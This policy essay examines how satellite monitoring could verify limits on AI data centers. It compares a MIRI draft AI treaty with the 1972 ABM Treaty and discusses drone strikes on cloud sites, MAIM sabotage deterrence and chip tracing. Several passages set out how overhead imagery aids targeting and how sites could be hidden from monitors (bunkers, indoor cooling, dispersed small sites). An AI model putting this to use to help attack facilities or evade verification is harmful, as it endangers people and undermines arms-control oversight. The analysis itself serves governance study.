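Overhead photographs used to estimate a data center's computing capacity also contain much of the information an attacker would want. They show where the site is, which buildings are working, where the power comes in and how the chips are cooled. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone at Horinger because it had too little cooling for AI chips. An air force could use the same observation to avoid wasting weapons on that zone.

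A data center's exact location matters less than a Soviet silo's did, and it is much less secret. Data centers are far larger. The one at Ajman has an announced footprint of 100,000 square meters and is not built to withstand a nearby explosion. Much of the power and cooling equipment is outdoors, so an attacker could stop the chips without reaching them. Some companies publish the locations of their sites, commercial databases list many others, and the Federation of American Scientists study gives coordinates with its photographs.

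Iran has already attacked data centers. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with it, drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), the company said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged infrastructure at a third, in Bahrain. The company's account is more specific than some reports, which counted all three as direct hits.

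AWS said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power delivery (Fortune, 2026). Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reported failures in banking and payments. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three groups of data centers serving the UAE region went offline, and that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's sites. Iran also threatened other data centers in the region. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considered the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

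The attack is good evidence that a government at war will treat data centers as targets, and that fairly cheap weapons can disable them. It is weaker evidence that anyone has yet tried to stop a rival from training an AI model, because it hit general cloud sites and the reported failures were mostly in ordinary services such as storage and databases.

The same war has produced evidence that satellites bought abroad can be used for targeting. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reported on 4 December that Iran had used a satellite from a Chinese company to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Before the sale, the company had used only 16 Nvidia chips to train an AI system to recognize military objects.

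Shilov's report is about bases and does not show that Iran used satellite images to choose or find the Amazon sites. Iran would hardly have needed images to find those buildings, since commercial databases list them. Images would be more useful for tracking aircraft and equipment at bases, and for checking the damage after a strike on either kind of target.

The owner of a data center therefore has to consider rival governments and anyone else who can buy an image or a satellite. Epoch studied Horinger using photographs from Vantor, a commercial supplier, and Huawei cannot know who else has ordered pictures of the same roofs or why.

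## Applying the 1972 rule to AI data centers

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a draft AI treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Its Article X, on intelligence gathering, follows Article XII of the 1972 ABM Treaty almost word for word, and they acknowledge the borrowing in their commentary. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. But anyone who wants to apply the 1972 rule to data centers will have to write something similar, so the two texts are worth comparing.

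### What the MIRI draft copies and what it changes

| Subject | ABM Treaty, Article XII | MIRI draft, Article X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of national technical means (NTM) | Each party "shall use" its NTM to check compliance, consistent with international law | Each party "uses" its NTM for the same purpose and on the same condition |
| Interference | Neither party may interfere with the other's NTM | No party may interfere with other parties' NTM |
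| Concealment | No deliberate concealment that impedes verification | The same |
| Existing practices | Exempts current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul | No exemption |
| Countries outside the agreement | No provision | Encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI activity there |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Bans retaliation and offers asylum |
| Inspections of suspected sites | No provision | Up to 20 a year in each country |

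Both governments in SALT I had spy satellites to protect. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join their agreement, but most countries have few or no satellites of their own. Such a country would promise not to jam or hide anything and get little protection in return. It might also get little information, because the draft's inspection agency must pass everything it collects to the United States and China, but Article X gives the other members no such guarantee.

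The encouragement to watch outsiders also leaves a gap, because Article X protects NTM that a party uses to check compliance with the agreement, and a country that never joined has nothing to comply with. Suppose India stayed out and China jammed an American satellite that was photographing an Indian data center. China could argue that the satellite was not checking anyone's compliance. SALT I left a similar question open about satellites over air bases, but negotiators of the AI agreement could settle this one by adding a few words.

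Scher and colleagues added whistleblowers and inspections because they do not expect NTM to detect every dangerous violation. At declared data centers, inspectors, cameras and instruments would monitor the chips continuously. If a government suspected a secret site in another country, it could request a challenge inspection, and that country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the draft agreement's Executive Council, whose original members are the United States and China. Article X makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so the two most important countries could apparently each veto inspections of their own territory. This is close to the Soviet position in 1970, when negotiators would discuss only inspections that the inspected government could refuse. If China refused a visit, the United States would have to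 rely on its satellites again.

Foreign inspectors might also get less physical access to military and intelligence data centers. NTM would therefore matter most at undeclared and military sites, where overhead photographs are least likely to show whether a site complies.

### Satellites, informants and hackers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses "national technical means" for any method that works without the suspected country's approval, including remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Sorting methods by how much cooperation they need is sensible, but this definition is broader than the 1972 term. The Soviets chose the word "technical," and Perry thought it excluded human spies. An engineer who tells a foreign government about a hidden data center is a human source, whatever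 his motives. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that a government could obtain electricity grid data through espionage, but Soviet negotiators said in 1970 that national means did not include espionage.

The wider meaning of NTM is harmless in a list of methods but would cause trouble in a treaty. Wasil and colleagues suggest a promise of non-interference, like the one in the START treaties, to help remote sensing. If negotiators extended that promise to all five methods, a government that arrested an informant would be interfering with NTM, and one that kept its customs records secret might be guilty of concealment. Few governments would sign a treaty with those terms. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by giving whistleblowers a separate paragraph, though they would still be asking China and the United States to let their citizens report secrets to the other government.

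Hacking is a harder case because it can reveal what the chips are doing, which satellites cannot. Article X keeps the 1972 condition that NTM must be consistent with international law. Photographing a site from orbit meets that condition, but governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign computer to read its files does.

Even if hacking were lawful, the rule could not sensibly protect it. Changing a company's passwords would count as interfering with verification, and encrypting its files would count as concealment. Every data center would have to leave foreign intelligence agencies a way in that criminals would also find.

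An intruder may also be preparing sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, treats spying as the first step towards an attack because it shows the attacker what to target. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. A company that finds foreign code in its cooling controls therefore has good reason to assume that the code is there for sabotage.

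Washington has tolerated some Chinese hacking. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions that may have exposed almost every American's phone data, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Hackers linked to the Chinese state were still inside critical American infrastructure after the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026, and Trump's comments seemed to equate Chinese and American behavior.

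This looks a little like the silence about satellites in the 1960s, when neither government approved of the other's spying but both tolerated it. But Moscow had no quiet way to stop a satellite, while companies routinely remove intruders from their networks, and neither government is likely to order them not to.

Negotiators could instead protect only sensors that receive what a site gives off, such as light, heat and radio signals, and exclude any method that enters a building or a network. The Soviets drew a similar line in 1970 when they accepted satellites but called the U-2 espionage. A tap on a cable outside the country would be hard to classify because it can copy traffic without changing it, but somebody has to tamper with the cable or get its owner's help. The main drawback of this rule is that it would protect the methods that reveal least about training.

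### Roofs, bunkers and encryption

A data center's roof hides its chips, but an ordinary roof would not count as deliberate concealment. Even if it did, the 1972 text would have exempted it as a current construction practice, an exemption that Scher and colleagues left out.

Leaving out the exemption for existing construction practices would help because a government could not then defend a hiding place by saying it had always built that way. Data center construction methods also change quickly, and an exemption signed next year would cover every design in use by then, including Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside for an analyst to count.

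The disadvantage is that disputes would depend almost entirely on whether concealment was deliberate. An operator might move its cooling equipment indoors to reduce noise for the neighbors, and thereby hide the best outside evidence of its computing power. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about a similar question in the 1970s, when American crews put shelters over Minuteman silos and said they were for protection from the weather. Because satellites can't determine motive, a list of accepted designs, or a duty to keep cooling equipment visible whatever the reason for moving it, would work better than a ban on deliberate concealment alone.

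Underground data centers would be a hard case for this wording. An owner could have an honest reason to put chips in a bunker, since Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026. Missile silos were also underground for protection, and satellites could still count them because the digging and the lids were visible. Negotiators could likewise allow bunkers if the owner declared them and left the power lines and cooling equipment in the open. Pumping the heat into a lake would be more suspicious. Wasil and colleagues list it as a way to evade detection, though an operator could say it saved money.

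Encryption is harder to fit into the rule. A complete ban on encryption would be out of the question for data centers, and a ban like SALT II's, which covered only encryption that impeded verification, would still apply to most of what a site does.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a better solution for missiles in the 1991 START I treaty, agreeing to give each other almost all the telemetry from their tests, along with any equipment needed to play it back. Scher and colleagues suggest that some countries could treat records of chip use similarly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would put purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centers. A separate data center verified by both sides would then analyze private information without exposing it. According to the report, verifying data centers could be possible within a few years if governments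 made a serious effort. But relying on hardware inside a rival's buildings goes well beyond NTM, and the 1972 rule would do little to protect that hardware.

### Sites that belong to companies

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they limited in 1972, so each could keep its promises by giving orders. But companies own most AI data centers. If Microsoft or Huawei covered its cooling units to hide its plans from competitors, the American or Chinese government would be responsible under Article X, and could meet that responsibility only if it had already passed a law forbidding such covers.

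Scher and colleagues point out that governments already monitor private businesses closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. These examples show that continuous inspection is practical, but they are less helpful on the political problem because those inspectors work for the plant's own government rather than for a rival.

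*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) says that people who borrow ideas from nuclear verification often confuse two kinds of it. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian. In the other, arms control verification, governments that have made a deal check on each other. The SALT rule belongs to the second kind, but a compute limit would need both, because China would have to check its companies and the United States would have to check China.

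In their comparison of AI proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that domestic enforcement works and do not ask how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules. If China reported that it had shut down a large site, an American analyst could check satellite images over the next few months for moving fans and water vapor.

Companies also build data centers abroad. One company may own a site in the United Arab Emirates and rent the chips to another, which may serve customers in a dozen countries. The host government is best able to remove a cover or admit an inspector, so it would need to sign the agreement.

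### Complaints and the US-Chinese talks

The Standing Consultative Commission, which handled complaints under SALT I, usually met a few times a year. That was fast enough for missile silos, which took months to build. But 1,000 H100 chips could reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days, so a commission on that schedule might receive the complaint after the training had finished.

Article XI of the MIRI draft requires a government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, allows ten days. A shorter deadline, however, makes it harder for governments to protect their sources. In the 1970s, American officials took time to work out how to describe a violation without showing the Soviets how they had seen it. The five-day deadline would favor the complaining government, which can prepare its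 complaint in advance, but neither side would have long to take such precautions once the argument began.

The Executive Council could also declare a violation and call for sanctions, which the old commission could not do. At first the council would include only the United States and China, and neither seems likely to accept such a finding against itself. In practice the council might do what the commission did and give both governments a private forum where they could agree to change a practice without admitting fault.

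The United States and China have taken early steps that could serve part of this purpose. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

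A channel for incidents lets one government ask the other what happened. The old commission did this too, and NTI lists "ambiguous situations" among the subjects it handled. But an official who asks about a suspicious data center also needs a rule to cite, which the channel does not provide.

The two governments have also wanted different things from such talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated an earlier AI dialogue mainly as a way to stabilize relations, much like talks on climate change, while the United States treated it as a matter of risk and security and ran it through the National Security Council and the State Department. Asia Times reported that in July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter American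 controls to follow.

A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticizes China for not setting out a clear public agenda for AI talks, which has let the United States shape many of the proposed topics. These views concern AI talks in general and are only indirect evidence about monitoring, but they suggest that Chinese officials might see a promise to leave American satellites alone as one more American demand. Moscow had less reason to see national technical means that way, because Soviet diplomats had proposed an early version of the phrase themselves in 1961.

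### Checking a limit and keeping a rival open to attack

Some supporters of monitoring want to confirm that a rival is respecting a compute limit, while others want to be able to stop the rival's project by force. Both groups would use the same photographs, just as verification analysts and war planners did in 1972, but they need different rules.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who belong to the second group, call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They would start with espionage and covert sabotage, and could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. This threat is meant to deter any country from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues want new data centers built in remote places so that an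 attack would kill fewer people. They compare greater openness about AI projects to the Open Skies flights.

Hendrycks and Khoja also draw on the ABM Treaty. The treaty kept both populations exposed to retaliation by banning nationwide missile defenses, and the non-interference rule protected the satellites that watched for illegal defenses. MAIM would similarly discourage countries from shielding their AI projects. They write that it would keep rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other."

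Whether the rule should allow bunkers depends on its purpose. An agreement on compute limits could let an owner bury a data center under concrete if others could still estimate its capacity. MAIM would work badly if everyone did that, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation.

The MIRI draft combines the two purposes. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence of work towards superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The member should normally try sanctions and other measures first, and the Executive Council would review its actions afterward. The other members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack or treat it as a provocation. SALT I had no comparable provision. The satellites it protected also helped to choose nuclear targets, but neither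 government had to acknowledge this in writing.

A government that joined would agree to leave its data centers visible and to let its rivals bomb them under certain conditions. Scher and colleagues reply that countries would act against such a threat anyway, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. They may be right about the first point, but it is much harder to believe that a government would leave an attack unanswered because the attacker had published the required statement.

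MAIM also lacks the ability to retaliate that made exposure tolerable in 1972. Soviet leaders could let satellites photograph their silos because enough weapons would survive an attack to strike back. Under MAIM, the exposed project is supposed to stay easy to destroy, and rivals would attack it before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They compare MAIM to attacks on Iran's nuclear program and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation.

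They could add that a country that lost a data center would still have its nuclear weapons, so it would be no more helpless than before. That is a good answer if AI remains one military technology among many. But they justify sabotage by arguing that superintelligence might make nuclear deterrence useless. A government that believes this has much more to fear from losing its project while a rival's survives.

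Mistakes would also have worse consequences under MAIM than under an agreement on limits. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and expect a rush to superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud service.

A hypothetical example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 large sites are secretly doing banned work. Analysts flag 45 of them, but they also flag one in five of the 950 innocent sites, which is 190. About four out of five flagged sites would then be innocent. These errors would be a nuisance if the next step were a question through a private channel, but if it were sabotage, most of the attacks would hit innocent sites.

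MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines for such attacks are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their red line is AI research that runs with no humans involved. They also argue that vague threats can deter, since nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the United States would bring a nuclear response. But a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, while nothing on the roof of a data center would show whether people or AI systems were designing the next model, so the satellites that the 1972 rule protects would be of little use for monitoring this red line.

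### How exposure might change behavior

A data center cannot move, and a cheap drone can disable it. Letting a rival watch its data centers might discourage a country from racing ahead, or it might tempt the rival to attack. It might also lead the country to build its next site somewhere harder to find.

Promising not to interfere with satellites adds very little to the risk of an attack on data centers. Commercial satellites already photograph the largest data centers, whose addresses are often public, so jamming a government satellite would not make these sites safe. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1972, when the United States had already photographed its missile silos.

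The promise not to conceal is a bigger sacrifice. A country that fears an attack can protect its chips by spreading them among many small buildings or putting them underground, but both steps also make the chips harder for anyone else to count. This is a serious difference from 1972, when American analysts could count even the safest Soviet weapons, submarines, in the shipyards before they went to sea.

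Koopmanschap and Barten think a government determined to hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed, although the larger site would be difficult to hide. They also give a rough upper limit on hidden computing. Manufacturers had produced about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which would be enough for ten secret sites with 100,000 chips each.

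The closest equivalent to a submarine shipyard is therefore a chip factory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. But chips leave a factory in boxes, so a satellite can't count them the way it can count submarines leaving a dock. Counting them would require the company's records or an inspector at the factory, often in Taiwan or South Korea, whose governments would have to agree.

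Whether better monitoring would prevent cheating also depends on how much each government thinks superintelligence is worth. In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's theory, new weapons raised the arming state's share from 30 to 70, and its rival had to detect 69 percent of failed attempts to build them for the deal to hold. If the weapons would raise the share only to 45, and the other numbers stay the same, the deal holds without monitoring. If they would raise it above about 81, the state gains by cheating even if its rival would detect every failed attempt.

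A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would be above 81. One that shares MIRI's fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, would be far below 45 and have little reason to cheat. Satellites make the most difference to governments in between.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, their critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two countries are probably only months apart in AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AI systems did all its AI research could suddenly pull far ahead.

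### How well the precedent holds up

The non-interference rule has usually been easy to agree on. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes Gottemoeller, who called it "one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement" in the New START talks. The rule requires no inspectors or new equipment, and the United States and China both have satellites they want to protect, so they might agree to it even if they could agree on nothing else about AI.

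But New START's negotiators were renewing a promise that the two countries had first made nearly forty years earlier, and China has never made it. The rule may also be easy to accept because two governments that already leave each other's satellites alone would only be promising to continue.

That modest promise could still be valuable if it kept fears under control. Satellite photographs did this in the early 1960s, when they led the CIA to cut its forecast of Soviet missiles. Epoch AI's low estimate for Horinger could similarly calm American fears about Chinese computing power. Panda warns that uncertainty about an adversary encourages expensive worst-case planning, and satellites can remove some of the uncertainty about large data centers.

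Arnold responds that the size of a data center is a poor guide to what its owner can do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. An analyst who had correctly counted every chip in China could still have failed to anticipate R1. Missiles were different, because a clever idea could not make one ten times as powerful overnight. This is a strong objection to using satellites to judge who is ahead, but a weaker one to using them to check an agreed limit on large sites, since that limit would apply to the chips themselves.

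Arnold also doubts that the two countries would tolerate each other's spying as the superpowers did, because a spy who learns how far a rival has progressed may also steal the methods behind that progress. This risk applies to hackers and informants, but a photograph of a cooling tower would not reveal how to train a model. His objection is therefore another reason to limit the rule to sensors outside the site.

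The rule would not expose the two countries equally. Arnold thinks China can monitor American AI work more easily than the United States can monitor China's, since security at American AI companies is lax and Chinese firms work closely with a secretive state. Satellites are therefore more useful to the United States than to China, and China could reasonably ask for something in return. However, Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which gives American analysts some information they never got from Soviet factories.

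Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests a more limited agreement than a ban. The United States and China would each declare any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it. This would give each country warning of the other's large runs without requiring either to stop. Satellites would help check that nobody had built a large site for undeclared runs. Daley admits that a country confident of winning would refuse, because the warning would help only its rival. He also says that arms control provides a method for thinking about AI verification, but not the strategic conditions that made some nuclear agreements possible.

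He worries most that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Access that gives a government more confidence also reveals more secrets. If negotiators restrict access, doubts remain, and opponents at home use those doubts to demand more access. Better AI analysis would help detect violations but would also extract more unrelated secrets from the same evidence.

The 1972 wording sets no limit on how good a government's sensors can become. A country that accepted the rule for today's satellites would also be accepting it for whatever an AI system could infer from their pictures in five years. The lack of a limit suited the United States in 1972, but China might prefer a rule that lists the permitted sensors, or one that both countries have to renew every few years.

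Panda thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political rather than technical, and expects the same for AI. Daley's account of the 1963 test ban talks supports him. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientist's calculation of how many visits were necessary. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

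An AI agreement could start in the same way, with a limit on very large data centers and no rule yet for small ones or for individual training runs. Both countries could check most of it from orbit. After the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground and continued them for decades. A company or government could similarly avoid a limit on large data centers by moving its training to smaller ones.
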